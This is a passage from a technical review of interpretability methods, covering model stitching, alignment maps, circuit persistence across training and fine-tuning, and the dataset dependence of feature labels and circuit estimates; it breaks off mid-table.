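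Whether two matched components do the same job probably depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Du and colleagues could add the base model's truth direction to the chat model without rotating it, but McCann's SAE needed a fitted rotation between an early and a late checkpoint of the same run. Independently trained networks also need a rotation or reordering.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether further training had changed how a language model represents the carry in addition. It patched in an activation from a problem with the opposite carry and measured how far the answer moved towards the digit that this carry would give. As a same-input control, it also patched in the other checkpoint's activation for the original problem and subtracted the result. This removes the disruption caused simply by patching between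 checkpoints.

The comparison gave no sign that the representation of the carry had changed. But at both checkpoints, a patch favoured the expected digit in only 42.2% of cases and never produced the complete predicted answer. The patches may therefore have missed much of the carry mechanism, which could be spread over more tokens or layers.

Subtracting the control doesn't correct for rotated coordinates. In the example with truth values, both patches give a reading of 0, so the difference is also 0. We therefore need to look at the control's result as well as the difference.

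A patched network can also behave unlike either of the checkpoints it combines. *Represented but misread* swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of the language model OLMo 2. On one set of texts, the base model scored −0.12 and the fine-tuned model −0.50. Patching the base model with the fine-tuned model's activations at the tokens after the text, from layer 12, moved its score to −0.50. Patching activations on the text itself transferred none of the difference, which located the change in the later tokens. In another comparison, however, the patched model scored −0.48 even though the fine-tuned model scored only −0.04. So besides checking that patching has a large effect, one should check that the patched output resembles that of the checkpoint that supplied the activation.

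### Why can unrelated networks be stitched together?

*Model stitching* joins the lower layers of one network, the sender, to the upper layers of another, the receiver. Researchers freeze both and train only a simple map between them, usually a matrix multiplication plus a constant. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver, they conclude that the two layers the map connects are functionally similar.

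Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that image classifiers of the same design could be stitched together without losing accuracy, even when one had learned from labels and the other without them. They took this as evidence that good networks learn similar representations.

However, they had stitched each layer only to the corresponding layer. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched every block of 16 small ResNets to every block of the others. A sender's layer could be stitched into almost any earlier layer of the receiver with high accuracy, even one far away, although they had expected it to work well with only one or two nearby layers.

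One explanation is that the map passes on only the class of the image, in a form that the receiver's upper layers happen to classify correctly. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's usual ones. The distance was typically larger than for a map trained to reproduce the usual activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

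Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) gave much stronger evidence that stitching can succeed without shared information in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to classify plain coloured images by colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then trained the stitching map on the coloured images, with red standing for one digit, green for another, and so on. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, compared with the digit network's 99% on its own task. The images contained no digits, so the colour network could not have represented any.

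They also got high accuracy without a sender. They generated a random point for each class, added noise to make a cluster around each point, and stitched these clusters into an ImageNet classifier. From the third block onwards, accuracy was between 97% and 100%, above the classifier's own 76%. They also used an ImageNet classifier as the sender for a network that recognised birdsong. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the stitched network reached 88% accuracy at the last layer, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on its own task.

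The geometry makes this less surprising. A matrix multiplication plus a constant can send any ten points in general position to any ten targets if the space has at least nine dimensions. If the sender puts each class in a tight cluster, the map only has to move each cluster to a place the receiver already gives the right label. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on. Accuracy fell as they added more noise to the random clusters.

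A common control is to stitch from a randomly initialised network. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes this as a measure of how much the map learns by itself. Hernandez and colleagues used it and found low accuracy, except when only a few random layers came before the map. But an untrained network doesn't sort images into clusters by class, so the control can't detect the problem that Smith and colleagues found.

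Failure to stitch is ambiguous too, because training may not have found a map that exists. A more basic problem is that a network's performance is not a reliable guide to its representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks and found that two networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. Robustness to noise in its weights forced a network to use a representation specific to the task, but good performance on new data did not.

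### Making the stitch harder to fool

One fix, called *direct matching*, is to train the map to reproduce the receiver's usual activations instead of the correct labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares direct matching with ordinary stitching. Balogh and Jelasity checked how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, and repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of finding the corresponding layer in another network. The transformer in this comparison is an image classifier.

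| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Ordinary stitching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. The stitching maps started from the direct matching solution, which never made this error, so training them on labels caused it. Balogh and Jelasity argue that this training produces activations unlike any the receiver normally encounters, even though the receiver still classifies them correctly. Direct matching prevents this, but it also penalises differences that the receiver ignores.

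*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* proposes a different repair, which looks for information the sender discards. For each training image, the method starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces almost the same sender activations as the training image. It then trains the map on these artificial images, using the receiver's responses to them as the target, and tests the stitched network on ordinary images.

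If the sender represents only colour, an artificial image needs the right colour but no digit. The receiver relies on shape, and these images contain no consistent shape, so the map can't learn a useful connection. The map must be trained on the receiver's responses, because the original labels would again let it connect each colour with a digit. On networks known to use different information, the method gave more intuitive results than ordinary stitching.

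### Exchanging information in both directions

Stitching works in one direction and replaces the receiver's whole activation. *Model Alignment Search* (MAS; Grant, 2025) is stricter because it works in both directions and replaces only part of the activation. It trains one rotation for each network so that the information that affects behaviour ends up in the same few coordinates. Exchanging those coordinates between networks should then exchange the behaviour.

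If Q_A and Q_B are the two rotations (each can also include an overall change of scale), the patched activation in network A is

h′ = Q_A⁻¹[(I − D)·Q_A·h_A + D·Q_B·h_B].

D keeps the shared coordinates and I − D keeps the rest, assuming both layers have the same width. Suppose each network counts objects and then produces one response per object. If A has counted three objects and B five, patching B's number coordinates into A should make A respond five times, and the reverse patch should make B respond three times. Training includes patches in both directions and between different inputs to the same network, and Grant reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

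Requiring A to keep the rest of its own activation makes the test stricter than ordinary stitching. In ordinary stitching, the map can use parts of the sender that have no effect on the sender's behaviour, and it needs to produce only one suitable activation for each answer. In Grant's counting networks, stitching was almost perfect with a map of rank 2, which can pass on only two independent numbers. MAS needed at least four shared coordinates to do comparably well.

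A recurrent network carries a running count from token to token, while the transformers in this experiment recalculated the count at every step. MAS detected this difference, with low accuracy between their hidden states, even though CKA and a distance-based measure suggested more similarity. In another test, recurrent networks trained on different number tasks each had a variable for number, but exchanging it between them worked less well than between networks trained on the same task.

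MAS also needs only one rotation per checkpoint, so 32 checkpoints need 32 rotations, while stitching every pair in both directions needs 992 maps. But most of Grant's experiments use small networks, and MAS doesn't guarantee that the shared coordinates exclude irrelevant activity.

### How flexible can the map be?

A sufficiently flexible map can align almost anything, which is a problem for every test that learns one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for *causal abstraction*, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Researchers often use *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to test whether a network implements an algorithm. DAS learns a rotation for one network, then checks whether swapping some of the rotated coordinates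 between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

The proof allows any invertible map, not only rotations. Its main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that no two inputs produce the same activation at a layer, and that for any required output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Each activation then identifies its input, so the map can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. It in effect looks up the input, computes the algorithm's variable, and selects an activation that produces the right answer after a swap.

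Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Pythia-410M starts to learn this task only around step 3,000 of training, but a flexible nonlinear map made the swaps work almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. A researcher using this map would conclude that the component existed before training. With a rotation instead, the accuracy of the swaps roughly followed the model's own ability at the task.

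The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. New inputs of the same kind are therefore a weaker test than inputs with new content.

Restricting the map to linear functions is not enough either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can join a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They imagine giving a language model an extra unit that represents the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything.

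A numerical example shows how this unit can still appear to control the verb. Suppose the new unit is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a second coordinate controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so we set the second coordinate to −1 for each, which makes "man" (−2, −1) and "woman" (2, −1). Suppose we then patch only the part of the activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1). Patching from "woman" into "man" adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes "are". The reverse patch subtracts (2, 2) and gives (0, −3), so the verb stays "is".

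These swaps suggest that the model makes verbs plural after female subjects, which it never does. Swapping either coordinate alone exposes the mistake, because the gender unit has no effect on the verb and the verb coordinate is the same for both subjects. In real language models, DAS with linear maps found such parasite features in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The learned rotations in MAS could in principle join directions in the same way.

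When we compare checkpoints, the safest maps are those we could apply throughout a network without changing its function. These are reorderings and positive rescalings of hidden units, and a single rotation of the whole residual stream space. We need a reason to use a more flexible map, such as independent evidence that the feature is encoded nonlinearly. In either case, we should fit the map to ordinary activations instead of the behaviour we hope to find, fix it before testing individual components, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network. If the procedure works equally well there, its success on trained checkpoints is no evidence that training preserved the component.

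## Which parts of a circuit persist as a model trains?

Because attention heads keep their positions during training, researchers can test the same head at many checkpoints, or find a whole circuit at each checkpoint and compare the lists of heads. Some of these studies conclude that circuits persist, and others that they migrate.

### Heads that lose their jobs

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of pretraining. One of their tasks was *indirect object identification*: after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The circuit for this task has three steps:

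1. *Induction heads* and *duplicate-token heads* detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. *S-inhibition heads* use this to direct later heads away from "John", the subject.
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to the other name and copy it to the output, while *copy suppression heads* lower the score of the repeated name.

The team gave each head a score for each kind of behaviour. The copy score, for example, measures how often a head would put a name among its five highest-scoring tokens if it attended fully to that name. Another score identifies *successor heads*, which make "12" more likely after "11", or "Friday" after "Thursday". These heads help with a different task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

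In Pythia-160M, individual heads did not keep these behaviours. Head (4,6), which is head 6 of layer 4, became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, (5,9), lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, just as (11,0) was gaining it. The model's performance on both tasks remained stable throughout these changes.

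Only the timing suggests that (11,0) took over from (5,9). Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may play a part, but they haven't established the mechanism. The successor score measures what a head would write if it attended to a number, so two heads can score equally without attending to the same numbers in the same prompts.

### How can the algorithm stay the same?

To test whether the name task still used the same algorithm, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step came from the expected kinds of head. They used *path patching*, which patches in one head's output from an altered prompt (here, one in which Mary gives the drink) but lets the change reach the final answer only through chosen receivers. The resulting change in the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" is the head's effect through those receivers. The score for a step is

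Σ |effect| over heads of the expected kinds / Σ |effect| over all heads.

The receiver for name-mover and copy suppression heads is the output. The receivers for S-inhibition heads are the name movers, and the receivers for induction and duplicate-token heads are the S-inhibition heads.

Once the circuit had formed, none of the three scores changed dramatically in any model with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The score for the last step stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%.

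These scores can stay level even when every head that fills a role is replaced, because the team reclassified the heads at each checkpoint. Suppose name mover P has an effect of 3 early in training and 0 later, name mover Q has 0 early and 3 later, and an unclassified head has 1 throughout. The score is 3/4 both times, although the two checkpoints have no active name mover in common. This is reasonable for a measure of role, and misleading only if someone takes a stable score to mean that (4,6) is still a name mover.

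The scores are also an incomplete test of role. A score of 50% means that half of a step's total effect comes from heads that fit none of the expected kinds, and those heads could start doing something else without changing the score. The scores don't cover the successor heads at all, because Tigges and colleagues ran this analysis only on the name task. We therefore know that accuracy on the year task held while the successor heads changed, but not whether the algorithm stayed the same.

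The team compared the lists of components directly for all four tasks. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then computed the *Jaccard similarity* between circuits, which is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Larger models generally had more stable circuits. Circuits became more similar to their final versions over training, but with many fluctuations, and the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training.

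Some of these fluctuations may come from the circuit search itself. If two heads are almost equally useful, a tiny difference can determine which one enters the smallest circuit. Running the search twice at one checkpoint, with different example sentences, would show how often this happens, but the paper includes no such baseline. This problem affects the path-patching scores less because they sum effects over whole groups of heads.

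### The same 72 heads after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, asked whether fine-tuned models still use the heads that their base model used. Their task puts seven objects into seven lettered boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", then asks what one of the boxes contains. In the language model Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups:

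- **Structure readers** (5 heads) gather information where the passage first mentions the box.
- **Position detectors** (20) work out where in the passage the right object is.
- **Position transmitters** (7) carry this position to the last token.
- **Value fetchers** (40) use it to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

A head can belong to more than one group if it acts at more than one token.

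The evidence that the middle groups carry a position comes from patching. Suppose two passages have no objects or box letters in common, and the answer is the third object in the first passage and the first object in the second. If these heads carry a position, patching their activations from the first passage into the second should make the model name the second passage's third object. Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it tended to do this.

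Prakash and colleagues then ran the circuit in the fine-tuned models with the same 72 heads. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average and left all the MLP blocks in place.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of 72-head circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
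| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. The old circuit therefore still worked after the arithmetic training, and it performed better on a task that the training data did not contain. Some of the improvement may come from the MLP blocks, which remained in place during the test.

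When the team searched for circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch, they found 175 heads in each and concluded that fine-tuning adds components. But the search has no clear cutoff for the number of heads. It began with 90 candidates in Llama-7B and 200 in each of the other two models, so some of the growth came from the search settings. The 175-head circuit from Goat-7B also reached 77% accuracy in the original Llama-7B, compared with 66% for the 72-head circuit, so many of the additional heads may have been useful before any fine-tuning.

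How much the circuits overlap depends on the measure. Of the 72 places in the Llama-7B circuit, 54 (75%) recur in the same group in Goat-7B. The Jaccard similarity is only 54/(72 + 175 − 54) = 0.28, because it counts every additional head as a difference. The percentage is the better measure of whether the old heads are still in use, and the Jaccard similarity is the better measure of whether the old list is still complete. Even the 175 heads in the Goat-7B circuit are not a complete list, since the model still answered 41% of the questions correctly with all 68 of its value fetchers removed. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

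Five of the missing value fetchers are still in the circuit, but the paper lists them among Goat-7B's position transmitters. Four of the five are still value fetchers in FLoat-7B, which was trained on the same arithmetic data, so their function may not have changed in Goat-7B. A head that both copies the object and influences other value fetchers could fall into either group after a small change in its measured effects. We would need a second estimate on the same model to tell whether the heads' function changed or only their classification.

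### What did patching between the models show?

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same passage, then patched the fine-tuned model's head outputs into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and patching the position transmitters also raised it substantially.

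Llama-7B's later layers could use these outputs without rotation. This is good evidence that the heads' output format stayed compatible, as the truth direction did in Du and colleagues' models.

Patching the value fetchers gives weaker evidence about where the improvement arose, because they come last in the circuit and their output already contains the benefit of anything that improved earlier. Suppose fine-tuning had improved only the position detectors. The fine-tuned model's value fetchers would attend to the right object more often, and patching their output into Llama-7B would raise its accuracy even if the value fetchers' own weights had not changed. The gain from the position transmitters suggests that at least part of the improvement came from earlier in the circuit.

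### Heads that reverse and recover

Fine-tuning on arithmetic doesn't specifically train a model to change how it tracks boxes. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) instead fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the name task itself, with either correct or deliberately wrong answers.

When the model was fine-tuned on correct answers, the existing heads became stronger. The average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names rose from 3.55 to 11.56 after three epochs and 26.83 after 100. The circuit also gained heads, but their contribution fell from 2.2 of the circuit's 11.50 gap after three epochs to 0.41 of its 26.65 gap after 100. One of the newly important heads, head 10 of layer 10, had been a backup that copied the name only when the usual name movers were missing. After fine-tuning, it copied the name all the time, and its direct contribution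 rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

In one set of wrong answers, the sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Five epochs of training on these answers moved the average gap to −11.06. The changes were mostly in heads that already belonged to the circuit. Head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, stayed in the circuit but now raised the repeated name's score and lowered the other name's. Certain heads that had opposed the name movers also stayed and reversed their effects, so they still opposed the name movers.

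The researchers then fine-tuned the corrupted models on correct answers. The original mechanism returned, and head 9 of layer 9 went back to copying the right name, more strongly than before the corruption. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss this loss and recovery. The fact that the same head resumed the same job suggests that the corruption left much of the underlying structure in the weights, although the paper doesn't compare this recovery with how a model learns the task from scratch.

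A head's role can also change during training without any corrupted data. Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) on few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Some induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, turned into *function vector heads*, which pass on a compact representation of the task and later dominate few-shot learning. A score for induction behaviour would show only the loss of that behaviour, not what replaced it. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the name mover role outlasted the head that had been performing it.

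### Do circuits migrate?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, conclude that circuits change substantially during fine-tuning, especially in attention. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on one task at a time while training each model to preserve its answers on a set of science questions. Their circuits consist of connections between individual weight matrices. The effect I(e) of connection e is the absolute change in the model's output scores when they patch that connection with an activation from an altered input. The *circuit distance* between checkpoints θ and θ′ is

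CD = Σₑ |I_θ(e) − I_θ′(e)|,

which they then divide by the largest range of effects to make tasks comparable. The *circuit stability* of a single checkpoint is

CS = E[ρ(C_s, C_s′)],

where C_s and C_s′ are circuits found from two random samples, each containing a fifth of the task's data. ρ is the rank correlation between the effects of all connections in the two circuits, and E is the average over pairs of samples.

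The table gives results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Recalling facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Recalling facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
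| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

In four of these tasks, the distance for attention is about two to three times that for MLPs, but in the pronoun task, the distance for MLPs is slightly larger. Chen and colleagues explain the usual pattern by saying that attention carries out skills, which move easily, while MLPs store knowledge in many more parameters, which makes it harder to move.

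However, the paper does not report the distance between two separate estimates made at the same checkpoint, which would not be zero. Suppose no connection changes, but each estimate of an effect has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The expected absolute difference is then 1.13s per connection, and these differences accumulate instead of cancelling because the formula adds up absolute values.

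The stability scores compare two estimates at fixed weights, as a baseline would, but they are rank correlations and can't be subtracted from a distance. The comparison between attention and MLPs needs a baseline because, in all five tasks, the attention part of the circuit varies more from sample to sample than the MLP part. We would therefore expect a larger distance for attention even if training changed both equally. Sampling error can't be the whole explanation, though, because the pronoun task has low attention stability and also the smallest attention distance.

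Circuit distance also doesn't distinguish a circuit that moves from one that gets stronger. Suppose three connections have effects of 4, 2 and 1. If training doubles them to 8, 4 and 2, the distance is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the strongest and weakest connections instead swap effects, giving 1, 2 and 4, the distance is 3 + 0 + 3 = 6. The distance is larger for the circuit that only got stronger, even after dividing both distances by the same range. Computing ρ between the two checkpoints would distinguish the cases, because ρ is 1 after the doubling and −1 after the swap, but Chen and colleagues compute it only within a checkpoint.

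The distance is hardest to interpret while a model is failing at the task. In one run on repeated sequences alone, accuracy fell from 45% to zero within two epochs and reached 88% after ten. The distance from the starting circuit was already 1.25 after the first epoch, when accuracy was 5%, and it was 1.35 at the end. Stability fell from 0.63 to 0.16 before rising to 0.89. The circuit found when stability was lowest depends mostly on which examples are in the sample. Tigges and colleagues also regard circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance as generally meaningless. The distance at the end, when both accuracy and stability were high, is better evidence that the circuit had changed.

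### Can an old circuit guide later training?

Some methods use a circuit to choose which parts of a model to fine-tune, and freeze the rest. This assumes that the parts that matter before training will still matter afterward. Chen and colleagues tested the assumption by training only the 800 most important components of a circuit found beforehand. On arithmetic problems, this worked better than training the whole model, but not clearly better than training 800 components chosen at random. Choosing components from a circuit found after an ordinary fine-tuning run gave higher accuracy.

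This result does not depend on circuit distance, so it is the paper's best evidence that an early circuit can be a poor guide to a later one. But the components that perform a task aren't necessarily the ones that need to change for the model to improve. For example, a name mover that already copies perfectly could be essential to the circuit and gain nothing from more training. The experiment is therefore evidence against using old circuits to decide what to train, but it does not show that the old components stopped contributing to the task.

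### How far do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different things.

| Study | Training | What the study compares | Kind of sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues, path patching | Pretraining | Share of each step due to the expected kinds of head | Role |
| Tigges and colleagues, Jaccard similarity | Pretraining | Lists of components | Place |
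| Prakash and colleagues, 72-head circuit | Fine-tuning on other tasks | Whether the old heads are still enough | Place and joint effect |
| Prakash and colleagues, patched positions | Fine-tuning on other tasks | What information each group carries | Role |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Fine-tuning on the same task | What each head attends to and copies | Response and effect, at a fixed place |
| Chen and colleagues | Fine-tuning on the same task, usually with another | Size of each connection's effect | Effect, at a fixed place |

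The turnover of heads in Pythia-160M is compatible with the persistence of the circuit in fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Head (4,6) lost its function over tens of billions of tokens, early in pretraining, when the model was still changing quickly. Fine-tuning usually involves far less training and starts from a model that already works. Both studies also found that the steps of the algorithm were more stable than the exact list of heads.

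A large circuit distance is also consistent with the 88% to 97% recovered by the old 72 heads. If those heads double their effects and a hundred others begin to help a little, the distance is large, but the old heads may still be enough. The difference between attention and MLPs does not conflict with the other fine-tuning studies. Prakash and colleagues left every MLP block in place, so they could not have seen one change, and Chhabra and colleagues report that the MLPs' role in the name task stayed the same.

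Studies disagree about what happens to a circuit when a model is fine-tuned on the task that the circuit performs. Chhabra and colleagues found that the original heads kept their functions and performed them more strongly, while Chen and colleagues describe critical components being replaced, even on examples that the model answered perfectly before fine-tuning. The models differ greatly in size, and Chen and colleagues usually also trained theirs to preserve another ability, which in their experiments increased the distance between the circuits before and after fine-tuning. But their measure would also give a large distance for the strengthening that Chhabra and colleagues observed, so replacement is not yet established.

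Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B's circuit unchanged in models fine-tuned from it. Doing the same with Mistral-7B would help settle the matter. If the old circuit still recovered most of the fine-tuned model's performance, the large distances would mainly reflect stronger effects and additional components. If it failed, but a circuit found from a second sample of data at the original checkpoint still worked at that checkpoint, that would be good evidence that the task had moved to other components.

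## Is it the same component when the inputs change?

Comparisons between checkpoints usually keep the inputs fixed while the weights change. We can also keep the weights fixed and change the inputs, for example from questions to novels or from short sums to long ones. The component then trivially keeps the same place, and also the same direction if we use the same probe or SAE throughout. But on the new inputs, it may respond to different things, affect the output differently or perform a different step.

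### Why does a match depend on the inputs?

Scores such as co-activation are averages over a collection of inputs, so they can change with the collection even though each latent's activity is a fixed function of the input. Suppose latents j and k both have activity 1 on every news article. On each recipe, one has activity 1 and the other has activity 0, and each is active on half of the recipes. If a share p of the texts are news articles and the rest are recipes, the average product of the two activities is p and each average square is (1 + p)/2, so their co-activation is 2p/(1 + p). This is 1 on news alone, 0.95 if 90% of the texts are news, and 0.18 if only 10% are. A researcher who used only news would wrongly conclude that the latents respond identically, no matter how many articles they collected.

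A component's effects also depend on the input, because later layers respond differently to the same direction on different inputs. For example, a latent for plural subjects can change "is" to "are", but it doesn't change "could", which has the same form for singular and plural subjects. The result of patching also depends on which input supplies the replacement activation.

### One unit, several meanings

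In an early study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that the same unit can appear to detect different things in different datasets. They took units from BERT's last layer and read the ten sentences that activated each one most. On questions from Quora, unit 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described past events and began with a date. Its top sentences from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

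Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences from units, compared with 14% of random sets. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Annotators found patterns for random directions in activation space just as often as for units, so finding a pattern does not show that a unit is a meaningful component.

This happens largely because BERT places similar sentences close together and the four datasets in different regions of activation space. Within one region, the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they resemble one another. The furthest sentences in another region also tend to resemble one another, but they may have nothing in common with the first group.

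Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that does not rely on the top ten sentences. They sorted each dataset into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some units are consistently related to some words, but such relations are much rarer than any one dataset suggests.

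The labels of SAE latents have the same weakness. A language model usually writes the label after reading texts that activate the latent, so the label is only a hypothesis about other texts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Three latents, in layers 6, 19 and 29, were labelled "references to coffee", but they were active on different parts of a text about coffee and had different effects when used for steering. The one in layer 29 was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent, labelled as referring to drinks such as wine and coffee, was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone.

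They also compared five coffee latents from layer 18 on five lists, each containing ten words or phrases chosen to fit one latent's label. The matching latent was the most active on only two of the lists. These are a few selected cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. One of the five latents generalised well. It was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model write about coffee.

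### Do longer sums use different heads?

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, compared how attention heads affect different kinds of addition. They sorted problems into 64 classes by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers being added. For each of 1,000 pairs of problems per class, they ran the language model Gemma-2-2b on one problem, patched in one head's output from the other, and measured how much more likely the other problem's answer became.

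Some heads, such as head 0 of layer 0, mattered in every class, but others mattered only in some. Two heads in layer 12 and one in layer 17 stood out when both numbers had the same length, while heads in layers 5 and 14 stood out when the second number had only one digit. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between algorithms as the lengths change.

The evidence that the model switches algorithms is indirect, because different heads can perform the same step, as the changing name movers in Pythia-160M did. Sampling error could also account for part of the difference. The model gets fewer answers right as the numbers get longer, so the heads' effects on the right answer are probably smaller and noisier. Suppose head effects correlate at 0.9 between two samples of short sums and at 0.4 between two samples of long sums. Even if the true effects were identical for short and long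 sums, the expected correlation between the two classes would be only √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Sun and colleagues do not report in the main text how well two samples of one class agree, so we can't tell how much of the difference between classes is real.

Similarity scores for whole layers also vary with the inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They correlated the 2,016 scores from one dataset with those from another. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the models that are most alike on one dataset are usually, but not always, the most alike on another. Agreement was lowest for specialised images such as aircraft and medical scans. Sampling error probably explains little of this variation, since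 10,000 images were enough to estimate CKA accurately even for a dataset as large as ImageNet. The study compared different models, and similarities between checkpoints of one model could be more or less consistent.

### A circuit is an estimate

Sampling error is a much larger problem for circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the search for a circuit as an estimate in three steps:

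1. For each connection e, measure S(e, x, x′), the change in the output on input x when we patch in the connection's activation from an altered input x′.
2. Average S over a sample of input pairs. This average estimates μₑ, the mean effect over all inputs of that type.
3. Keep the connections with the largest averages.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half the mean. When the effect was estimated with a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

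The last step can turn small errors into large differences. Suppose two connections have mean effects of 1.00 and 0.97, and each effect varies independently across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. In about a third of samples of 100 inputs, the weaker connection will look stronger, and it will be selected if the circuit has room for only one of them.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 *bootstrap* samples, each picked at random from the original inputs with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit using each one. The mean Jaccard similarity between these circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

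A new dataset is also a new sample, so circuits from new datasets of the same size should vary about as much as circuits from bootstrap samples. The gap between the two suggests that the datasets differed in some other way, such as size. It does not show that changing the prompts matters less than resampling them. The average for paraphrases also leaves out one of the three tasks. A baseline for sampling error therefore has to use samples that match those used to compare input types, both in size and in how they were drawn.

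The circuit found also depends on the search settings. For the chat version of Llama on a year-completion task, changing two settings produced a circuit with a Jaccard similarity of 0.086 to the most typical circuit. The two circuits shared three connections, but because one had 10 connections and the other 28, their similarity could not have exceeded 0.36.

### When does a difference between input types count?

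The *split-half comparison* is the circuit counterpart of the re-estimation baseline for SAEs. We randomly split the inputs of each type into two halves and search for a circuit on each half, using the same settings. We then check whether circuits for different types overlap less than the two circuits for the same type, and repeat with new random splits to see how much the overlaps vary.

Suppose the overlap between types is 0.60 and every circuit has 100 connections. The table shows how many connections two circuits share for two possible baselines.

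| Overlap within one type | Shared within one type | Shared between types | Difference |
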